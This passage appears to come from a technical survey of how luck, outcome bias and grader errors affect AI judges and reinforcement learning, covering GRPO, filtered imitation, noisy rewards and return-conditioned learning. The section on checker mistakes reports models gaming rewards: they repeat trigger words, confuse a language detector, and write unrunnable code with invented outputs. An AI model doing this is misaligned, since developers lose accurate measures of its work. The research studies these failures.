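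However, a model may recognise a famous experiment from its training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. A classic puzzle asks whether someone is more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely. Jev answered the original puzzle correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. A test of outcome bias would therefore need new cases.

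It should also record probabilities as well as choices. Jev always declined to invest in a project not worth continuing, but in the original version of the task, money already spent raised its probability of investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%. A bias like this would not show up in the verdicts, but it would affect training if the probability served as the reward.

Nakayashiki cites two studies that give some evidence on hindsight bias, a related error. A 2024 study by Almeida and others repeated an experiment on legal responsibility with language models that are now very old, and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. In a 2026 study by Matsuura and others, models' judgments shifted when given a patient's complete clinical timeline. Neither study replaces the direct test of outcome bias.

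Hiding the result from an AI judge may not prevent outcome bias, because the judge's training data may include the result. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to propose trades as if it were September 2008. The model can draw on training data about the following months, and earlier research found that this advantage can persist after researchers remove names from the material. Hiding results should work better for new tasks, such as a coding attempt made the same day.

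The closest evidence on how AI judges respond to an uninformative result is in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, though some of the other drops were tiny.

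The low score was random, so, like a death in surgery, it was not evidence about the quality of the work. But the models weren't told that it was random, and a genuine earlier score would have been evidence. The ratings therefore show that an irrelevant result can influence a judge, but not that the judge reasoned badly. The models tested are also older ones. A warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its effect on the ratings.

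Reading a judge's explanation is unlikely to expose outcome bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels describing an answer as recent or written by an expert shifted models' verdicts, but the models rarely mentioned the labels in their written reasons. Some of Baron and Hershey's subjects likewise believed they had ignored results that had clearly affected their ratings.

A more promising approach is to have the judge record its evidence before scoring. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), models compared summaries that carried misleading labels about who or what had written them. The labels affected the models' judgments much less when the models first wrote notes on each criterion, citing passages from the source, and then scored the summaries using only those notes. The same procedure might reduce the influence of outcomes if the judge writes its notes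 before it receives the outcome.

### Do judges notice bad reasoning behind a right answer?

When an AI judge grades a maths or science solution, the result is usually the final answer, and the judge may overlook bad reasoning if that answer is correct. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) named this *fallacy oversight* in *Justice or Prejudice?* and included it in CALM, a catalogue of twelve biases in AI judges.

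Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test in October 2026 with newer models. A judge compares two correct solutions to the same problem, one clearer than the other. The researchers then replace the clearer solution with a version that has nonsensical reasoning but the same final answer. A judge that pays attention to the reasoning should now prefer the other solution. The score is

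$$\text{oversight} = \text{share of verdicts that stay the same} - \text{share that change by chance}$$

where the chance share comes from sending the original prompt twice.

GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the broken reasoning in 35 of 100 cases beyond chance, and GPT-4o in only 1. Among five judges from 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 overlooked it in 2, Qwen3.8-27B in 4, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 5, GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score may partly reflect a different bias. It strongly favoured whichever answer came first, so it would often have kept its verdict regardless of the reasoning.

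These are fairly good results for the current judges. By comparison, rewriting a solution in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance. But the broken reasoning was absurd. In a problem about the price of a pen, the solution cited "quantum shopping", unicorn horns and a dragon's scale before reaching the correct price of $1. A judge that rejects this could easily miss a subtle mistake, such as misreading the poles of a magnet. The test also lets the judge compare the bad solution with a sound one, which a grader that scores one answer at a time can't do.

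The test also doesn't measure how much a right answer sways the judge, because both solutions always have it. A closer equivalent of the bypass experiment would use a single solution with a subtle flaw. Researchers would tell some judges that its final answer matched the reference and others that it didn't, and ask all of them to rate only the reasoning. Since a wrong answer is legitimate evidence that a step is wrong, the researchers would also have to point out the flaw to every judge, as Baron and Hershey told every student the risk. Any remaining difference in the ratings would be outcome bias.

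## Does luck average out when a model trains on the results of its own attempts?

Training a language model involves thousands of attempts or more, so a method that succeeds by luck on some attempts usually fails on others. If luck varies independently between attempts, the failures tend to outweigh the successes and the method becomes rarer. But more training makes the method more common if the same accident earns a reward every time.

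### Copying only the successes

Filtered imitation looks especially exposed to luck, because it copies every lucky success and throws the failures away. But a method that fails often also leaves few successes to copy. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe the effect precisely: training on successes alone moves a model towards its earlier mix of attempts, reweighted by reward. Suppose a model uses method $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its attempts and succeeds with it at rate $q_i$. If it copies its successes perfectly, the method's new share after one round is

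$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,q_i}{\sum_j p_j\,q_j}$$

In other words, training multiplies each method's share by its success rate and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.

If a model splits 1,000 attempts evenly between a method that works 90% of the time and one that works 30% of the time, the better method produces 450 successes and the worse one 150. When the model trains only on these successes, a quarter of its training data consists of lucky successes from the worse method, but that method's share of attempts still falls from 50% to 25%. If the model then makes fresh attempts and trains on those successes, the share falls to 10%, and a third round brings it to 3.6%.

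The fresh attempts are essential because a developer who keeps reusing the first 600 successes gets a model that uses the worse method 25% of the time, matching that method's share of the data. Le Roux and colleagues note that a model trained only on successes stays close to the policy that produced them, which limits its progress until it draws new samples.

| Success rates of the two methods | Worse method's share at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
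|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30%, fresh attempts | 50% | 25% | 10% | 3.6% |
| 90% and 30%, same data reused | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% and 10%, fresh attempts | 95% | 68% | 19% | 2.5% |
| 60% and 50%, fresh attempts | 50% | 45% | 41% | 37% |

The third row continues the hard task from the first section, where 68% of the successes were lucky. Training on mostly lucky successes can still improve a model if its attempts overall were even worse. In the last row, the two methods succeed at similar rates, so luck averages out slowly.

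These figures assume that success rates stay constant and that every success counts equally. They don't apply to keeping only the highest-scoring trajectories, which can favour gambles even with fresh samples.

Discarding failures also wastes information. In experiments on maths problems, Le Roux and colleagues got better accuracy from the same data by training on failures as well as successes. But naive training on old failures can eventually ruin the model, because it can keep improving its objective by pushing the probability of a recorded failure ever closer to zero. The team's algorithm therefore gives a failure less weight as the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

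### What GRPO does with a lucky success

GRPO learns from failures as well, but it gives every success in a group the same advantage, whether or not it was lucky.

Wen and colleagues proved that this still favours sound reasoning on average. As before, let $s$ be the share of attempts that are sound, and let sound and unsound attempts succeed at rates $A$ and $B$. In a large group, the average reward is $\mu = sA + (1-s)B$, and the average advantages are

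$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-s)(A-B)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-s(A-B)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $A$ is larger than $B$, the average is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more likely.

With $s = 0.3$, $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.1$, the average reward is 0.34 and the standard deviation is about 0.47. A lucky success gets an advantage of about +1.39, the same as any other success. But for each lucky success, nine unsound attempts fail and get −0.72 each. Unsound attempts therefore average −0.51, and sound ones average +1.18.

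The theorem covers a simplified version of GRPO on a single prompt, and it gives the direction of learning but not how far it goes. The pressure can be very weak. On an easy question where unsound attempts succeed 80% of the time instead of 10%, the averages shrink to +0.19 and −0.08. This may help explain why Wen and colleagues still found flawed reasoning behind many right answers after training had made nearly all answers to easy questions correct.

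### Small groups and successful shortcuts

The theorem also assumes a large group, but the experiments in this section used between 4 and 16 answers per prompt. For example, a group of two might contain a sound attempt with a 60% chance of success and an unsound attempt with a 40% chance. GRPO updates the model only if their results differ. The sound attempt is the only one to succeed 36% of the time, and the unsound attempt is the only one 16% of the time, so almost a third of the updates favor the unsound attempt.

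*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, the random change that accompanies natural selection in a small population. The noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves it. Errors also tend to cancel out over many small updates, as long as the luck in each update is independent.

On hard prompts, a group may contain no sound attempt. If 5% of attempts are sound, this happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight. Any success in such a group is lucky, but it still gets a large positive advantage. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the update shifts probability from some unsound answers to others. These shifts are random if all unsound methods succeed equally often, but if one method succeeds more often than the rest, the shifts favour it.

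If a model never produces a sound attempt, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can't reliably teach methods that the model never samples. However, their analysis treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out methods that a model learns on easier problems and then applies to harder ones.

The theorem also leaves room for shortcuts, because one unsound method may do better than the group average even when unsound attempts do badly as a class. Suppose a model starts with 10% sound attempts, 20% attempts that use a fairly successful shortcut, and 70% attempts that hardly ever work. Its average success rate is 22.5%. Under GRPO, the unsound class gets an average advantage of −0.18, consistent with the theorem, but the shortcut gets +0.66. Filtered imitation with fresh attempts would change the shares as follows.

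| Method | Success rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 90% | 10% | 40% | 61% | 74% |
| Shortcut | 50% | 20% | 44% | 38% | 26% |
| Everything else | 5% | 70% | 16% | 1% | under 1% |

The shortcut's share more than doubles at first, because most of the other attempts are hopeless. It declines later, when the main alternative is sound reasoning. If a developer stopped after one round, the model would rely on the shortcut more than it did before training, even though its accuracy had risen from 22.5% to 59%.

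If the shortcut worked 95% of the time, the model would eventually come to rely on it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias from earlier training may happen to produce right answers, and that GRPO would then reinforce it. Repeated training favors whatever succeeds most often, which can include guessing when an honest "I don't know" never earns a reward.

### Luck that never changes

Everything so far assumes that an unsound method faces new luck on each attempt, but the correct answer to a given question stays the same. Training on many four-option questions discourages the habit of picking B when unsure, because B is wrong about three times in four. But if a model sees a small set of questions many times, it can learn to pick B on a specific question where B is correct, because that choice is right every time.

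A similar problem arises when an event happens only once. A model might be trained to advise the bypass patient from the first section, with his actual result as the reward. If he died, every attempt that recommends surgery is scored as a failure, and ten thousand attempts repeat the same bad luck. Records of 100 similar patients would be far more useful, because their survival rate would usually fall within about three percentage points of the true 92%. A training set with many attempts per case can therefore look large but contain very few independent results.

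Grading mistakes may also repeat within a group. In one audit from Gupta and Joshi's survey, a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean the checker failed on all of them or none. At that level, eight attempts provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Part of the correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between prompts.

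### Graders that make random mistakes

A lucky success can also come from the grader. In terms of its false-positive rate (the share of bad attempts that it rewards) and its false-negative rate (the share of good attempts that it rejects), a grader's discrimination is

$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

This is the same kind of quantity as $A - B$ in Wen and colleagues' theorem. If the mistakes are random, an unsound attempt that gets the right answer by accident has the same effect on training as a wrong answer that the grader accepts by accident.

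Rad and colleagues worked out how $J$ affects learning under GRPO. They sort attempts at a prompt into good and bad, and let $p$ be the probability of a bad one. In the simplest version of their model, it changes over training time $t$ according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Above zero, bad attempts become rarer. At zero, the model drifts without learning, and below zero it gets worse. Rad and colleagues sum up the range above zero as "rate, not fate": a noisier grader slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. By their estimate, a grader with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

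The equation also implies that, with a perfect grader, a hard prompt on which 95% of attempts are bad improves about 12 times more slowly than one on which half are bad. Luck may therefore persist longest on the prompts where it accounts for the largest share of successes.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems with eight attempts per problem. They flipped the rewards at random to produce different error rates and repeated each condition five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

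| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory well. Even a grader that rejected 70% of correct programs helped the model learn, whereas a slightly misleading one destroyed its ability. The theory's claim about where learning ends is less certain, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still behind.

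At $J = 0.3$, false positives did slightly more damage than false negatives. The equation suggests this is because a grader that makes only false negatives gives out few rewards when a model solves few problems, so the rewards' standard deviation is small and GRPO magnifies each one. According to the same theory, false negatives should do more damage late in training, because the last errors disappear faster with a grader that never rejects good work.

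Noise can also lower the endpoint if developers penalise the model, as many do, for moving away from its starting version. In Rad and colleagues' model, training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower $J$ weakens the effect of the reward, so more bad attempts remain. Gupta and Joshi report a study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise.

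Another study in their survey, by Lv and others in 2025, found that some models can tolerate a lot of noise in their rewards. With the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on only 30% of questions were reversed, although $J$ was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

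Real AI judges can do worse than their accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges with 81% accuracy or less left a model worse than when it started. A judge with 81% accuracy that saw equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a $J$ of about 0.6. The theory would then predict steady progress, so the errors were probably not random.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

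A model gains little from a random false positive, because repeating the answer may not earn the reward again. A systematic false positive depends on something in the answer, such as a word or a format, which the model can repeat to earn the reward again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding mistakes to a perfect arithmetic checker.

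Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the perfect checker. Each problem appeared only once, so the models couldn't gain by memorising individual answers.

| The checker's mistake | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips rewards at random | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects right answers written in a common maths format | Delay |
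| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses |

False negatives did surprisingly little lasting harm. The checker that rejected English answers at first marked almost every correct answer wrong. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both could then learn arithmetic.

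False positives caused the lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi's summary gives a final accuracy of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, against 85.6% with the perfect checker. Yet neither checker ever rejected a right answer, so $J$ could not fall below zero. The simple theory gets the "python" case wrong because it treats all bad attempts as equally likely to earn a reward.

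Suppose 10% of a model's attempts contain the trigger and always earn a reward, while the others succeed 20% of the time. If those rates stay constant, then under the rule for filtered imitation the trigger's share rises to 36% after one round, 74% after two and 93% after three. Here, repeated training makes the honest method rarer because the trigger succeeds more reliably.

The two words had different effects because the model behaved differently with each. With "Certainly", it mostly opened with the word and then did the sum properly. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. In one example it gave −33.054 when the right answer was 79.637.

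Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. In further runs with three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and usually to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

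A checker's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to its effect on training. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so right and wrong answers earned almost the same reward and the models had little to learn from. A stricter version accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It had a lower initial error rate but led to a worse final result, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

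Using a perfect grader on every tenth step mostly rescued the runs that would otherwise have stalled. Preventing collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Some systematic errors spread much less than "python" did. In Zhang's study of MBPP, weak tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on other problems, and the share of rewards going to false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. This is probably because a wrong program that passes three particular tests doesn't help with the next exercise.

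Wrong answer keys do more damage when they match errors that the model already makes. In a 2026 study cited in the survey, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Such a key rewards the same wrong answer on every pass, and the model already tends to give that answer, whereas reversing the rewards on a question, as Lv and others did, spreads the reward over many different wrong answers.

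The survey's evidence is fairly narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of long agent tasks, where one attempt can take hours and developers can run fewer repetitions.

### When every reward is luck

A grader that flips a coin has a $J$ of zero, so training on its rewards should teach a model nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths. Coin-flip rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1.

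The effect did not carry over well to other models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a maths competition held after the model's training data ended. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its accuracy on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

GRPO compares rewards within a group, so coin-flip rewards give right and wrong answers the same average advantage of zero. The improvement must therefore come from something else in the training or from the way researchers measured it.

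Shao and colleagues found that, before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run any. Those answers were right 61% of the time, and the rest 28%. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same instruction made most of the other models less accurate.

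This changes how to interpret the collapse in the arithmetic experiment. Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding any answer that contained "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. The word had the opposite effect in the other models because their code went with invented outputs, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B's code went with right answers. A reward that ignores correctness can help if it happens to strengthen a good habit.

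It is less clear why random rewards would strengthen that habit. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so an update can raise the probability of an already likely token by more. When they removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared consistently.

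Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary updates were at least 17 times as large as its effect. They also saw gains in a stronger Llama model and in QwQ-32B, which suggests that the gains aren't unique to Qwen2.5-Math.

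Chen and colleagues offer the model's strength as an alternative explanation. A strong model produces few wrong answers for the coin to reward, so random rewards do less damage. This explains why strong models are more stable, but not really why they improve. In the researchers' calculation, the damage is the loss of the learning signal that correct rewards would have provided, and a strong model loses less because it had less to gain.

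A simpler possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems in training, which is known as contamination. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them correctly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift the model from reasoning towards recalling stored answers.

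But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained an average of 4.5 points, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one, when the earlier version had written the answers, and 13.7 points, compared with 2.9, when the later version had written them. Since both versions trained on the same data each time, the difference in gains must come from what each model could already nearly do.

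Individual runs varied widely. In the group that gained 4.5 points on average, one of the 16 runs raised the model's score from 13.5% to 80%. Singling out that run as evidence that random rewards work would itself be outcome bias. The modest average gains are a much better guide.

Some of the reported gains may also come from weak starting scores. In a critique of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a better prompt. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless placeholder text could raise its accuracy substantially.

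Researchers haven't settled on one explanation, partly because their studies used different prompts, models and settings. In studies of lucky rewards, higher accuracy after training therefore doesn't prove that the model learned from the results. Gupta and Joshi recommend running a random-reward control, using more than one family of models and testing on problems newer than the models.

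## When does choosing the best-scoring trajectories teach gambling?

Many tasks have graded results, such as profit, speed or points in a game, rather than just success or failure. If a developer trains a model only on the highest-scoring attempts, the model can learn to gamble, because a risky method can produce most of the top scores even if it does badly on average.

Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 1, while a gamble gives 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. A model that picks each action half the time and makes 1,000 attempts will get 500 returns of 1, about 50 of 5 and about 450 of 0. The best 5% of these trajectories are the winning gambles. A model that copies only those will always gamble, and its average return will fall from 0.75 to 0.5. More attempts can't correct the mistake, because the model no longer makes any safe attempts to copy.

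If the model instead copies every attempt in proportion to its return, the safe action's share rises to two-thirds, because the safe attempts earned 500 in total and the gambles 250. The share then rises to 80% and 89% over the next two rounds.

| What the model copies | Safe action's share afterwards |
|---|---|
| Attempts in proportion to their return | 67% |
| Every attempt that paid at least 1 | 91% |
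| Only attempts that paid 5 | 0% |

So a cutoff isn't always harmful. A cutoff of 1 works better here than weighting by return, because the safe action always reaches it and the gamble rarely does. A cutoff becomes harmful when it is so high that only lucky trajectories reach it.

### How high is too high?

Russo (2026) analyzes this trade-off in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* and proves that when each outcome is simply a success or a failure, copying the successes exactly never lowers a model's success rate. The guarantee extends to graded returns if the developer rescales them to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each trajectory with a probability equal to its return. In the example above, this keeps all 50 winning gambles and one in five safe attempts, or 100, so the safe action's share is again two-thirds.

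A cutoff instead favours the actions that clear it most often, regardless of their average reward. Russo illustrates this with 100 options that a model initially chooses equally often. One reliable option gives an average reward of 0.9, with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5 and are volatile, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The table shows the effect of three rules, calculated for a typical volatile option.

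| Rule for keeping an attempt | Reliable option kept | Volatile option kept | Reliable option's share, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability equal to the return | 90% | 50% | 1.8% |
| Return above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Return above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% |

A cutoff of 0.8 separates the options better than the cautious rule does. At 0.99, the reliable option almost disappears from the training data, although it is by far the best choice. In Russo's own calculation, raising the cutoff also improves the result only up to a point, after which the model gets worse than it was before training.

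A developer who keeps "the top 5%" may not know which side of that point the cutoff is on. The developer can't tell from the scores alone, since a return of 0.99 looks like excellent work. Checking how the same method scored on its other attempts helps.

### Asking a model for a high return

Return-conditioned learning keeps all the trajectories and labels each with its return, but it can have the same problem when the user requests a high return.

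With unlimited data and perfect training, Bayes' rule determines what the model will do. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy that collected the data took action $a$ in situation $s$. Among the trajectories that went on to earn a return $g$, the share that took action $a$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives a formula for the model's policy. The model starts from the old policy and makes an action more likely if the requested return followed it unusually often. The formula doesn't include the action's average return.

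In the two-action example, the model always gambles when asked for 5 and always chooses the safe action when asked for 1, because the gamble never yields exactly 1. A realistic request may therefore seem enough to prevent gambling.

The gambling environment built by Paster and colleagues shows why that isn't enough. It has a safe action that always pays 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles also pays 1 about half the time, but its losses are heavy enough to bring its average down to −2.5. The policy that collected the data chose each of the three actions a third of the time. Of the trajectories that earned exactly 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took this gamble. On a request for 1, the model copies those proportions and earns

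$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5) \approx -0.17$$

The model loses money on average when it could have had the requested return for certain. The gamble's losses have different labels, so they don't affect how the model responds to this request. More data doesn't help, because it only gives the model a more precise estimate of the same misleading proportions.

Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks with Decision Transformer, a popular return-conditioned model. They compared it with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the average future return of each action, and with ESPER, their proposed fix. The table shows each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

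| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (disputed) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the training games came from a strong player, and the other half came from a player that stacked pieces in that column and relied on the opponent failing to block. A win by stacking has the same return as a win by good play, so a model asked for a win imitates a mix of the two.

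The paper's table gives Decision Transformer a score of 0.80 on this task, but its text gives a maximum of 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. A simpler network trained the same way scored 0.24, so the lower figure seems more likely. That would put Decision Transformer well behind conservative Q-learning. ESPER did better than Decision Transformer in either case.

In the game 2048, a player slides and merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random. The model received a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. Increasing the training data from 250,000 steps to 5 million did not improve the return-conditioned model.

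### When does a request for a high return work?

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return-conditioned learning comes close to the requested return under three conditions:

- **Coverage.** From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories earned the requested return.
- **Near-determinism.** In any situation, the chance that an action has something other than its usual result is at most $\epsilon$.
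- **A consistent target.** After each reward, the amount still requested falls by exactly that reward.

If a task has $H$ steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return achieved} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

For a ten-step task with $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if 10% of the trajectories earned the requested return. If only 1% did, the bound rises to 10.2, which guarantees nothing because no trajectory can earn more than 10. When a return is very rare in the data, even slight randomness could explain most of the trajectories that earned it.

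In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero, so there is no shortfall. The model then acts optimally if the user requests the best achievable return and the data contain it. The theorem is therefore much more useful for a puzzle with fixed rules than for a market.

Another example from the paper shows that choosing a better target can't always solve the problem. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad action succeeds 10% of the time, but the policy that collected the data chose the good action in only 10% of attempts and the bad one in the rest. In 1,000 attempts, each action produces 90 successes. A model asked for success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, when it could have succeeded in 90%. The only other possible target is failure, which would be even worse because the bad action produced 810 of the 820 failures.

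The model has still improved a great deal, because the original policy succeeded only 18% of the time. Russo gives a formula for the gain. In a one-step task like this, the relative improvement from copying successes is

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the actions' success rates}}{\text{average success rate}}\right)^2$$

with each action weighted by how often the old policy chose it. Here that is $(0.24/0.18)^2 \approx 1.78$, which matches the rise from 18% to 50%. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the same formula predicts a rise from 50% to only 50.005%. With a plain success-or-failure target, then, the usual problem is timidity, which further rounds on fresh attempts can correct. Gambling comes from a target that doesn't match the real aim, such as an extreme return.

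Coverage can be a problem even when the environment has no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task of this kind in which the better opening move leads to larger rewards, but the recorded policy rarely made the follow-up moves needed to collect them. After the worse opening, it collected the smaller rewards more often. Most requests for a fairly high return therefore lead to the worse opening. For a task with $H$ steps, it takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ trajectories before requesting a higher return leads to the better opening, which is ten billion trajectories for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each step can avoid this by combining good parts of different trajectories.

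### Can repetition correct the mistake?

Return-conditioned learning might improve with fresh attempts, as copying successes does. Upside-down reinforcement learning is a family of methods that repeats return-conditioned learning with new attempts each round. The model attempts the goals it is given, a program labels every attempt with the goal it actually reached, and the model trains on all of them. An attempt that missed its goal therefore becomes an example of how to reach a different one.

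In a stochastic environment, it also trains the model on outcomes that happened by chance. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a small counterexample. A model is asked to reach room A half the time and room B the other half. One action leads to A 60% of the time and to B otherwise, and the other action does the reverse. The best policy is to take the action that favours the requested room, which succeeds 60% of the time.

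Suppose the model already follows this policy. Of the attempts that end in room A, 60% took the right action for A, and 40% were trying to reach B and missed. The program labels them all as examples of reaching A. After training on them, the model takes the right action only 60% of the time, and its success rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$$

One round of training has made a perfect policy worse, and further rounds leave it at 52%. More data would not help either. If the actions always led to the intended room, no attempt would miss and the policy would stay perfect.

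Reward-weighted regression doesn't have this flaw. It multiplies the probability of each action by the action's average return and then rescales:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average return over all the actions the old policy might take. This rule raised the safe action's share to 67%, 80% and 89% at the start of the section. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that the rule never lowers the average return and eventually reaches the best policy. The proof assumes positive rewards, unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy exactly, so these guarantees may not hold for a real neural network.

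*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) shows that upside-down learning becomes reward-weighted regression if the model trains only on attempts in which it reached the goal it was aiming for. In the two-room example, this removes the misses that damaged the perfect policy. A model that starts by choosing at random would take the right action 60% of the time after one round, 69% after two and 77% after three. However, discarding many attempts slows learning.

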